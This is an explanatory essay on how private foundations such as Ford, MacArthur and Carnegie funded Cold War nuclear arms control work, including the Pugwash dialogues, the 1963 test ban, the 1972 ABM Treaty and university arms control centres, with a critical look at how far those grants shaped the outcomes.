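# What private foundations achieved in nuclear arms control, and what carries over to AI policy

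## Which foundations paid for nuclear arms control, and how to tell whether it worked

Nuclear arms control is the body of agreements and practices through which rival states limit their nuclear weapons and reduce the chance of using them. Governments negotiate and sign the agreements, but from the 1950s on, private donors, most of them American foundations, paid for much of the work around the negotiations. They funded unofficial meetings between American and Soviet scientists, university posts for people who wanted to study the subject, research on how to detect cheating, and campaigns to win Senate votes for treaties. Philanthropies now make similar grants for work on artificial intelligence (AI), and they can use the nuclear record to get some idea of what those grants might achieve.

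### What states agreed

*Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a Congressional Research Service reference work, includes a broad definition of arms control, which covers every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit the damage if it comes and cut the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament goes further and eliminates a type of weapon. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (2025), calls arms control "a conservative alternative to nuclear disarmament". On this view, American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s wrote the arms race into law while each side went on to accumulate tens of thousands of weapons. The Congressional Research Service partly agrees, noting that Cold War agreements rarely made either side change its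 planned forces much, though the talks were often one of the few channels between the two governments. Critics on the opposite side object that arms control restricts the United States in return for promises that other countries may break. A foundation that helped bring about a treaty did only as much good as the treaty did, and people still disagree about how much that was.

The first of the main agreements came in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side's missile defences to its capital and one missile site, and SALT I, which capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first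 to cut nuclear arms instead of capping them. It scrapped both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Each side had more than 10,000 deployed warheads in 1990, and in the START treaty of July 1991 both promised to go well below 6,000. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, lowered the limit on deployed warheads by another 30 percent. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a chronology by Masters and Baumgartner, also covers the American withdrawals from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START expired in February 2026. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, reports that no negotiations on a successor had begun by December, although the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks"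 when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Limits of this kind do little good unless each side can check whether the other is keeping to them. Verification is the technical and legal means of checking, such as satellites, seismometers, inspectors and data exchanges. It also gives governments less reason to plan for the worst, because they know the size and make-up of the opposing force.

### Who paid, and for what

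The Ford Foundation was an early funder, paying for an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT faculty in the early 1960s. Later it supported meetings between American and Soviet scientists, and from 1973 it gave large grants for university centres. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president from 1966 to 1979, had been John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, so the foundation had close ties to the officials it hoped to inform.

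The MacArthur Foundation started its peace and security programme in 1984. Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had been a White House science adviser, led the effort and recruited Ruth Adams, a veteran of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. Over seven years Adams gave $133 million to 655 recipients, including universities such as Harvard and Cornell and individuals such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The foundation reports in *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* that it has made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants since 1984, totalling roughly $550 million.

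The Carnegie Corporation of New York was the other very large nuclear funder in recent decades. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund worked on a smaller scale. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, a US association of donors, the fund, Ford and the Rockefeller Family Fund together spent about $7 million between 1974 and 1982 on building up anti-nuclear groups. A San Francisco civil liberties campaigner started the Ploughshares Fund in 1981, as a movement to freeze the building of nuclear weapons gathered strength. The Philanthropy Roundtable calls Ploughshares the largest philanthropy on the topic, citing more than $100 million in grants, but MacArthur has given over five times that.

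Ploughshares is a public charity under US tax law, while Ford, Carnegie, MacArthur and the Rockefeller funds are private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one main source, usually a family or a company, and spends it mostly on grants. A public charity raises money from many sources. Ploughshares had about 2,000 individual donors in 2014, and several of the big foundations gave to it too.

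Private foundations and public charities face different rules on lobbying. The IRS taxes private foundations on money they pay to influence legislation (*Private foundation taxable expenditures*), which in practice bars them from earmarking grants for lobbying. They may still give general support grants, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit. Such a grant stays untaxed even if a public charity later uses it for lobbying, provided the foundation did not earmark it for that (IRS, *General support grants to public charities*). A public charity may earmark money for lobbying, but the sum counts against its own lobbying limit (Alliance for Justice, *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change*, 2021).

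Under the US lobbying regulations for public charities (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*), a treaty that needs Senate consent counts as legislation from the moment the president's representative starts to negotiate it. Studying how to detect underground explosions is research, but asking senators to vote for the test ban that rests on that research is lobbying. The law therefore pushed foundation money towards the early stages of a policy, before there was anything to vote on.

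Much of that early work took the form of talks. Joseph Montville, a US diplomat, coined the phrase "Track Two diplomacy" in the early 1980s, when the practice was already decades old. In a Track II dialogue, influential private citizens of rival states meet unofficially to develop ideas that their governments might take up. Talks that serving officials join in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), by Peter Jones, a scholar and practitioner of such talks, describes how organisers keep the meetings small and quiet, repeat them over years and invite retired senior officials because ministries will listen to them. Practitioners face what they call the "autonomy dilemma", in which people close to government can get a hearing for an idea but often think alike, while independent people think more freely but lack contacts in office.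 Officials may also resent the talks. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, more than once had American diplomats tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track II initiative.

Foundations also paid to train people. According to Evangelista, Bundy and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that the arms control specialists of the Second World War generation would retire without successors. They wanted to build what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share knowledge and contacts and advise governments. Members of these networks often end up in office themselves. Bonnie Jenkins, for example, did research at Harvard with MacArthur support and later became the State Department's under secretary for arms control.

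### Four phases, and a small sum of money

Evangelista sorts American funding for university research on peace and security into four phases, but cautions that each contains traces of the others. In the first, from the Second World War into the 1960s, much of the money came secretly from the government, through the Office of Strategic Services and then the CIA, and most of it went to Princeton and Yale. The 1970s and 1980s were the "Golden Age", when Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur openly funded arms control research. After the Cold War, most of the large foundations lost interest. Ford turned to social justice and education at home, while MacArthur kept funding the field but widened its programme to include migration, refugees and sustainability.

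The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a partial revival in funding, though much of the new money had little to do with arms control. The Pentagon's Minerva programme began in 2008 and gave social scientists $15 million to $20 million in most years to study subjects of strategic interest, until the second Trump administration ended it in 2025. The foundations of Charles and David Koch, libertarian industrialists who disliked military ventures abroad, spent about $25 million on university security centres between 2015 and 2019. MacArthur put $100 million into work on nuclear risks between 2015 and 2020 and then wound it down.

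The scheme fits universities better than dialogues or campaigns, and its dates are approximate, since Ford was already funding arms control study a decade before the "Golden Age" began. Evangelista calls the account "idiosyncratic" and draws heavily on the history of Cornell, where he teaches.

Private funding was small compared with government spending in every phase. Alexandra Toma, who has worked for a network of peace and security donors, estimates in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that private grants on nuclear issues total about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million between 2014 and 2020. Toma compares the total with $63.4 billion a year of US government spending, or about $1,350 of public money for each private dollar. MacArthur's forty years of nuclear grants would cover about three days of that spending. Toma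 was writing to persuade new donors to enter the field, but even if the private total were several times higher, it would still be tiny compared with government spending. No foundation could match the budget of a weapons programme, so grants could work only by changing what officials knew, whom they trusted and which proposals were ready when they looked for one.

### Five tests of a grant

Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security work from 1987 to 2005, has made one of the largest claims for such grants. According to the foundation, many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, came from MacArthur grantees. As a result, Benedict said, "we went from 68,000 down to about 12,700 warheads". The two figures roughly match the world's stockpile near its peak in the 1980s and in the early 2020s.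 Even if the foundation's account of the grantees is accurate, there is room to doubt that their ideas led to this reduction. Five questions help explain why.

One test of a grant's influence is whether the work it funded came before the decision. In 1981 Reagan proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles, and in 1982 he proposed deep cuts in strategic warheads. He and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and START followed in July 1991, months before Congress passed Nunn–Lugar. The ideas behind that Act cannot explain reductions that the two governments had already agreed to. MacArthur's earlier grants may have contributed to those treaties, but that would need separate evidence.

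Even work that came in time could only have had an effect if it reached someone with the power to use it. In Global Brief, Jones writes that ideas from an unofficial meeting can pass to officials, or the participants can take official jobs themselves. Both routes leave traces that a historian can look for, such as a briefing paper, a name on a delegation list or a passage in a minister's memoirs. A general feeling that experts had changed the climate of opinion is much harder to check.

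Benedict's claim is weakest in accounting for other causes. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed, and the US government spent billions of dollars removing nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit the fall in the American and Russian stockpiles to a series of treaties that both Republicans and Democrats supported. Separating these causes is difficult even with good records because, as Toma notes, politicians seldom admit publicly what changed their minds.

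Judging a grant also requires asking what would have happened without it. Another donor or a government might have paid. Jones names the United States and the Scandinavian countries among the sponsors of Track II talks, so a foundation was not always the only available source. John Holdren, later Obama's science adviser, doubts that anyone else would have funded one MacArthur project, which put American scientists aboard a Soviet warship to take measurements. He was well placed to know, but he was also on MacArthur's board at the time. Timing can matter too. Officials can and will act on an idea only for short periods, which political scientists call policy windows, so a grant from another donor two years later might have come too late.

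The last question is whether the result lasted. Of the treaties listed above, only the 1963 ban still binds both the United States and Russia. The reductions have so far outlasted the agreements, since both countries hold far fewer warheads than in 1990, but the Arms Control Association describes the major nuclear powers as racing to improve their arsenals and in some cases to enlarge them. Together, the answers to the five questions support a smaller claim than Benedict's. MacArthur grantees may have helped shape one law, which dealt with weapons that might otherwise have stayed where they were.

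Most people who have written about these grants gave the money, received it or sat in the meetings, so their accounts need care. Matthew Bunn, who says that MacArthur's spending left people "in far less danger of being incinerated", is a former grantee. Evangelista's programme at Cornell drew on Ford and MacArthur money for decades. Hostile accounts need the same care, because opponents of a cause have reasons to exaggerate the power of its donors. The Philanthropy Roundtable, for example, disapproves of the freeze movement and puts "a handful of major donors" at the heart of it. Documents from the time are better evidence than later recollections, and testimony is more credible from officials who owed the funder nothing. The record of who paid for what is also incomplete. The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation financed one of Evangelista's own books, on Russia's wars in Chechnya, and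 its programme officer asked him not to acknowledge the support.

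## Scientists' dialogues and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs were the first regular meetings at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. They grew out of alarm about fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, was much more powerful than its designers expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris. The crew fell ill and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats the accident as the start of a new wave of opposition to nuclear weapons, in which scientists disputed official claims that fallout was harmless. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists had signed. The signatories asked scientists around the world to meet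 and look for ways to avert nuclear war.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman with interests in coal, steel and railways, offered Russell money for the meeting if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how Russell and his colleagues turned this down, along with a similar offer from the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the scientists in Monte Carlo. They hoped for money without conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957. Then the Suez crisis made travel uncertain, and they went back to Eaton. In July 1957 he brought 22 scientists from ten countries to Pugwash, including four from the Soviet Union.

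Eaton paid for the first two conferences and for the fifth, in August 1959. He also lent his staff, which may have mattered as much as the money. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her secretaries worked overnight to give participants a record of each day's discussion by morning, and at the second conference they processed nearly 1,000 pages. The organisers of the fourth meeting, at Baden in Austria, used neither Eaton's money nor his staff. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the conferences from London, thought that Baden was less effective, probably because of poor organisation. The participants also spent part of the meeting accusing each other over the stalled official talks on a test ban, which better organisation would not have prevented.

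Eaton's politics and love of publicity caused trouble for the conferences. He held other gatherings at the lodge every summer, and reporters usually confused them with the scientists' conferences. On American television he compared the FBI to the Gestapo. He wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and made a public statement about the second conference although the organisers had decided to publish nothing. In 1960 he received the Lenin Peace Prize. The American organisers feared that Americans would see the scientists as Eaton's puppets. In September 1960 a news agency quoted him as saying that his next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three American members of the organising committee replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Eaton had not started the conferences, had no say in their content and would not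 fund another.

The scientists had good reason to break with Eaton. Unofficial talks are useful only if officials in both capitals will listen to the participants, and U.S. officials could easily dismiss an American who came home from an event with Eaton's name on it. But the scientists had no other patron.

### Living on small sums

Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes figures from the historian Paul Rubinson, who reviewed the research on Pugwash for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. In 1963 the American branch, US Pugwash, estimated that it needed $50,000, or about $410,000 in 2019 prices. In most years it operated on roughly half that. It took in $21,000 in 1964 and spent all but $500. In October 1965 it had $12,418, expected $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation and faced $26,450 in expenses. The Ford Foundation began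 to give substantial help in 1965 and 1966, at one point about $20,000 a year.

Karnofsky concludes that philanthropists provided most of the support for Pugwash, but that fits the American branch better than the conferences as a whole. According to Kraft and colleagues, host countries' science academies paid for the conferences in the 1960s. Rubinson, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, writes that each national group paid for its own scientists' travel. The Soviet Academy of Sciences backed the Soviet delegates, and the Communist Party gave them written instructions on what to argue. Western donors mostly paid for Western scientists to attend and for a small office to keep running between meetings.

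Ford also paid for a smaller and more private dialogue. After the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, some of the American and Soviet participants stayed on for talks that developed into the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist, led the American side. A bilateral group could discuss issues in more detail than a conference of many nations. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically examined before, calls the scientists "icebreakers" who kept up contact even during the Vietnam War, but he also describes the limits of the big conferences.

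Another series, the Dartmouth Conference, began in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organised it for writers, business people and other public figures. The Ford Foundation helped fund it early on, and the Kettering Foundation supported it later. Participants discussed Soviet-American relations in general, so it is hard to link the conference to any one treaty.

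Pugwash still depends on grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York gave its American branch two years of general support in December 2025, according to the foundation's *US Pugwash* (2025).

### The test ban of 1963

From 1958, American, Soviet and British negotiators in Geneva tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. They got stuck on underground explosions, because seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies.

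At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a way round this. Each country would accept sealed automatic seismic stations on its territory, which journalists came to call "black boxes". Instruments near the source would pick up weaker tremors and record them more clearly, so fewer events would look suspicious enough to need a visit. No foreigners would have to live at the stations. The host country could not alter the recordings without breaking the seals, which experts abroad would notice.

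Soviet diplomats raised the idea in Geneva before the end of the year. On 19 December, about three months after the scientists' meeting where the proposal began, Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended the Moscow conference in 1960 and much later started MacArthur's peace programme.

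The proposal then failed. The Americans asked for eight to ten inspections a year and later for seven, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three. Informal conversations with Americans had given him the impression that about three would be enough. Cousins, who carried messages between the two leaders, recalled Khrushchev complaining that he had persuaded his ministers to accept inspections, only for the Americans to raise the number. Unofficial contact had produced the proposal, but it also contributed to a misunderstanding that made Khrushchev less willing to compromise.

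In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban all others. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no sealed stations or inspectors. The scientists' work on verification therefore concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not cover.

Other pressures fit the terms of the 1963 test ban better. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and people in many countries feared fallout. A ban that stopped most fallout addressed that fear, and both militaries lost little because they could still test underground. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to show that they could agree on something. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* calls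 the treaty "hastily arranged" after the crisis, although it also presents Pugwash as a useful back channel throughout the period.

Some scholars give the conferences more credit. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse (2020) survey the research and cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who saw Pugwash as a source of new ideas behind both the 1963 treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Karnofsky reports that Rubinson found people closely involved in the negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. Their testimony deserves weight, but it could mean only that the meetings kept the subject under discussion and let each side learn how the other thought. That would be a real contribution, though a small one compared with the Cuban missile crisis and the fallout protests. Ford's grants to US Pugwash can account for little of it, since the foundation's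 substantial help began about two years after the 1963 treaty.

### Why a defence can speed an arms race

The case that the scientists influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is stronger, because they brought an argument that Soviet leaders had at first rejected. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. Most people at first think it can only do good, since it protects people and threatens nobody.

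Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 300. The other can make up the loss by adding 300 warheads, which is usually cheaper than building the defence. Since nobody knows how well a defence will work in a war, the second country will probably add more to be safe. The first country then faces a larger arsenal and has a reason to expand its defence and its own missile force.

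A missile defence can also make a crisis more dangerous. Without one, a country that struck first and destroyed 800 of its rival's 1,000 warheads would still expect 200 in return. With a defence that could stop 300, it could hope to survive the reply unharmed, even though that defence could not stop a full attack. Its leaders would have more reason to attack, and the rival, knowing this, would have more reason to fire before losing its weapons.

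American experts worked out this argument at home. They discussed such matters in, among other places, the Harvard and MIT study group that Ford supported. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists among its participants Doty, Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, who later served as Nixon's national security adviser during the ABM negotiations. Pugwash gave the Americans a way to present the argument to people who could reach the Soviet leadership. Kraft and Sachse quote the political scientist Emanuel Adler's description of Pugwash as a "switchboard" between networks of experts, which fits the ABM case well.

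### How Moscow changed its position

In January 1964 the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Soviet strategists at the time planned to strike first if they believed an American attack was coming. To them a defence was simply an advantage, and the Americans' worry about stability made little sense.

The Americans continued to make their case in smaller meetings. Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group and a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. The evidence comes from two American scientists who met him before and after. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (1989) writes that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, then helped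 persuade their government to accept the idea of a treaty.

Persuading the Soviet leadership took several years. In June 1967 President Johnson and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey. McNamara explained why missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin replied angrily that defending one's people was moral and attacking others was not. Three years after Udaipur, the Soviet scientists had either failed to reach Kosygin or failed to convince him.

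At a Pugwash conference in 1967, Soviet participants disagreed in front of foreigners about limits on ABMs. A leading scientist spoke for limits and a military official spoke against them, and the Soviet political leadership noticed. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December. In June 1968 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969, when the Soviet delegates themselves said that missile defences could be destabilising. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM treaty in May 1972.

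### Evidence for the scientists, and rival explanations

Much of what historians know about the Soviet side comes from Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, which Kraft and Sachse call a landmark study. Evangelista found that the scientists had personal and institutional ties to the leaders who made the decision, and that they were arguing for limits in the years when those leaders came to understand the American case. But he found very little evidence that the scientists made the argument to the leaders directly. Such evidence may never turn up because, as Kraft and colleagues point out, many of the relevant papers remain classified. They add that the influence of an informal channel is hard to assess even with good records.

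A draft report from September 1972, which Evangelista found among Millionshchikov's papers, comes close to a Soviet verdict on Pugwash. It reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash for the Academy's leadership, four months after the ABM Treaty and SALT I were signed. In it Millionshchikov named six agreements that he thought had come out of Pugwash proposals, including those two and the 1963 test ban. He explained that the participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems".

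Millionshchikov wrote his report at the time, which makes it better evidence than recollections from the 1980s. But he led the Soviet group and was writing for the institution that backed it, so he had every reason to claim success. His list of six agreements in a decade is too long to be credible, and it includes the test ban, which left out the scientists' best-known proposal. His account of how ideas travelled is more believable than this list.

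Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. Missile defence was expensive, and the economy was under strain. The technology was disappointing, and they had cut back their plans for the system around Moscow. If Brezhnev's advisers already thought that an effective defence was out of reach, he gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty with the Americans. Evangelista's slides also mention that the Soviet Union had by then reached rough equality in nuclear forces, which allowed its leaders to accept limits without accepting inferiority.

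Nixon's supporters argued instead that the American programme had served as a bargaining chip. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would deploy a limited ABM system after all, and in June 1968 Gromyko made his announcement three days after the Senate voted to keep paying for it. Given this timing, fear of an American system probably did make Soviet leaders take limits more seriously. But it does not explain why Soviet scientists had begun to favour limits in 1964, three years before the American decision to deploy. The programme also became a weaker bargaining chip as protests against ABM sites spread in American cities, and Nixon's own version survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969.

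These explanations do not exclude the scientists' influence. High cost and poor performance are good reasons to stop building a defence, but a government can do that without a treaty. To want a treaty, Soviet leaders had to believe that an American defence would harm them. They could have learned the stability argument from McNamara and other American officials instead, and they may have repeated it in the talks mainly because the Americans liked to hear it. The scientists had the advantage of making the case in Russian, to people who trusted them, before official negotiations began. The evidence supports the view that they made Soviet leaders more willing to accept a broad limit, and perhaps to accept it sooner, but it does not show that the treaty would have failed without them.

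The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, and American and Soviet negotiators built on it in later agreements. But it prevented little construction of missile defences in the short term, because neither country was close to a defence that could stop a full attack. The Soviet nuclear stockpile also kept growing fast after 1972.

### How much the case proves

Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, which had paid for the history project that produced Rubinson's review. He thought the review made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had pushed international politics towards cooperation and disarmament, and that it had struggled for money, most of which came from philanthropists. Together, these claims suggest a very high return on grants of tens of thousands of dollars.

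Karnofsky noted that he had not examined the full evidence for the claims about influence, since Rubinson had reviewed other people's research and had not made a detailed case study. He also doubted that donors could find such bargains again, because total giving is far higher than in the 1960s and he found it hard to imagine influential conferences of top scientists struggling to raise $500,000 a year. The American branch's budget understates the cost of the ABM result, because it leaves out the host academies, the Soviet share and the smaller meetings, where much of the persuading happened.

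A case study posted online in 2022 started an argument about the ABM episode. Its author, who relied heavily on Evangelista's book, considered two accounts about equally likely. In one, Soviet technical advisers had lost faith in missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits whatever the scientists told them about stability. In the other, some of them still hoped to build a working system, and the scientists' argument made the difference. The author rated the evidence that the scientists changed their government's view as only weakly positive, but called the episode a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, with potentially very large effects.

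One reader objected that the argument was inconsistent. If the leaders were already more likely than not to sign, Pugwash had raised the odds of a treaty but not decided the outcome, and the author should have quantified the claim. A doctoral student working on the history of arms control asked whether the author considered the meetings necessary for the treaty or only helpful, and warned against choosing a case because it was famous for succeeding. The author answered that the meetings were probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits itself, though not for the treaty as a whole. The author had chosen the case to see how much such a dialogue can achieve at best, since a few large successes may account for most of the method's value.

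That is a reasonable aim for a donor who can accept many failures. But it needs a case of clear success, and on the author's own estimate there is about an even chance that the Soviet leaders would have agreed anyway. The case is more useful as evidence of how a dialogue can work, because it shows scientists changing the views of well-connected colleagues through repeated meetings over years. It does not support the common claim that unofficial talks generate new ideas, because the Americans arrived with their ideas already formed.

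People close to Pugwash have sometimes claimed less for it than its admirers do. Frank Barnaby, its executive secretary in the late 1960s, wrote in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987) that the organisation had begun to fade away with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament "still totally unfulfilled". Complete disarmament is a harsh standard, since no government has come near it either. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write more mildly of a "modest impact on world politics".

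### Gorbachev's advisers

The largest claim concerns the 1980s. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Rubinson writes that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Rubinson names two of Gorbachev's advisers in this connection, Georgii Arbatov, a specialist on the United States, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had attended Pugwash conferences. The historian Lawrence Wittner extends the claim to the whole anti-nuclear movement, and Rubinson thinks Gorbachev would probably not have become the leader he did without the movement.

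Gorbachev's testimony is unusually good evidence because he owed Pugwash's donors nothing and was the person whose mind was supposed to have changed. But it may have been a courtesy to an old campaigner, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want fewer weapons, above all the cost of the arms race to a failing economy. Even if Wittner is right about the wider movement, Pugwash deserves only a share of the credit.

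The scientists' influence is easier to trace on a single decision. In the mid-1980s Moscow refused to cut its missiles unless the United States gave up Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence, known as Star Wars. Evangelista's slides quote Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, who told Soviet colleagues in Moscow in April 1985 that American support for Star Wars would disappear if both sides began to disarm. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists also came to doubt that the system would work. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on Star Wars as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. Stone made his argument nearly two years before the decision, but Soviet physicists could judge the weakness of Star Wars for themselves, and Gorbachev badly wanted an agreement.

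## University centres and the training of arms control experts

The argument against missile defences that American scientists took to Udaipur in 1964 was part of a theory only a few years old. In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought physicists, economists and lawyers together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work out what two hostile nuclear powers could usefully agree on. The participants included Wiesner; Hans Bethe, who had helped to build the atomic bomb; the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling; and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist.

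In *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Michael Krepon, who co-founded a Washington think tank, traces two of the books that shaped the field to that meeting. The Twentieth Century Fund, a private research foundation, published one of them, Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Donald Brennan edited the other, a collection that grew out of an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. President Kennedy called the issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the Academy's *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*.

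### The theory of 1960

The participants wanted to reduce the pressure to strike first in a crisis. According to notes from the study, Schelling said that an arms race between forces built to strike first might never end, while one between forces built to retaliate might level off.

Suppose a country needs two missiles to be sure of destroying one enemy missile. If two rivals each want to be able to disarm the other, each needs twice as many missiles as the other has. Both can't reach that goal at once, so both keep building. If instead each wants only to be sure that 200 of its missiles would survive an attack, and hides them in submarines that the enemy cannot find, about 200 missiles are enough. If one side then builds another hundred, the other need not respond. The theorists therefore wanted each side to protect its own retaliatory force and not threaten the other's.

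They did not aim at disarmament. One speaker, John Phelps, warned that complete disarmament might produce a situation "over which we would have little control". They also thought that some limits did not need a treaty. The lawyer Roger Fisher argued that a country can create a norm by consistently observing a limit, and that other countries may come to treat the norm as custom.

Scholars disagree about how much this theory shaped the treaties. Emanuel Adler makes the main case for its influence in *The emergence of cooperation*, which credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating a shared international idea of arms control. Adler was close to that community, and his curriculum vitae lists a fellowship at Harvard's arms control centre from 1987 to 1989 (Adler, 2020). The historian James Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability cannot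 by itself explain the negotiations, because the superpowers also used them to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

Paul Doty (1991), in *Arms Control*, presents the 1972 ABM Treaty as the model of an agreement based on the theory, but adds that most negotiators concentrated on numerical limits instead. The theory's influence is therefore easiest to see in the ABM Treaty, the only one for which there is also evidence that scientists took the argument to Moscow.

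### Ford's grants of 1973

Universities trained few people who could apply arms control theory. Evangelista repeats, with some doubt, a story that Doty and Bundy planned a set of university centres over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Bundy then bypassed the Ford Foundation's usual procedures. In March 1973, after a panel of consultants had reported, the board appropriated $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security.

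Harvard, where Bundy had been dean, received $3 million, two-thirds of the total. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva were also among the first recipients, and Stanford got a similar grant at about the same time.

At Harvard the money paid for eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in the first year. By the second year there were 21, and Doty led a staff of four. The centre hosted more than 400 research fellows over the next quarter-century. Its staff also taught undergraduates and published a journal, *International Security*. The Harvard Crimson reported that Ford promised another $4 million in 1977 for a permanent centre at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government.

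Some of this would have happened without Ford. The chemist Franklin Long had founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, and its first project, a study of the American air war in Indochina, came out before the Ford grant. Harvard also had an older international affairs centre, where Schelling and Halperin had worked on arms control in the 1960s. Ford's money mattered most for scale, since it paid young researchers to specialise in a subject that few departments taught.

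Ford also tried to make the centres last, with mixed results. In 1978 it offered Cornell a $500,000 endowment if the university added $250,000 and paid the programme at least $30,000 a year, rising over time, on top of the endowment's income. Evangelista reports that Cornell never made the annual payments. In 1983 a vice-president suggested in an internal memo that the university might be "delinquent", but later attempts to make administrators honour the promise failed. By then Bundy had left Ford, and the foundation's interests were changing. Harvard's centre did better because the Belfer family became its new patron and endowed it again in 1997.

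### The 1980s wave

Carnegie Corporation of New York started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983, when relations between Washington and Moscow were poor. Its new president, David Hamburg, thought that American policy rested on poor knowledge of the Soviet Union. The programme spent about $50 million by 1990, about half of it on work concerning the Soviet Union. The total was several times Ford's 1973 appropriation, even after adjusting for inflation. Carnegie made large grants to Columbia, Stanford, the University of California, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties, to train specialists in Soviet foreign and security policy.

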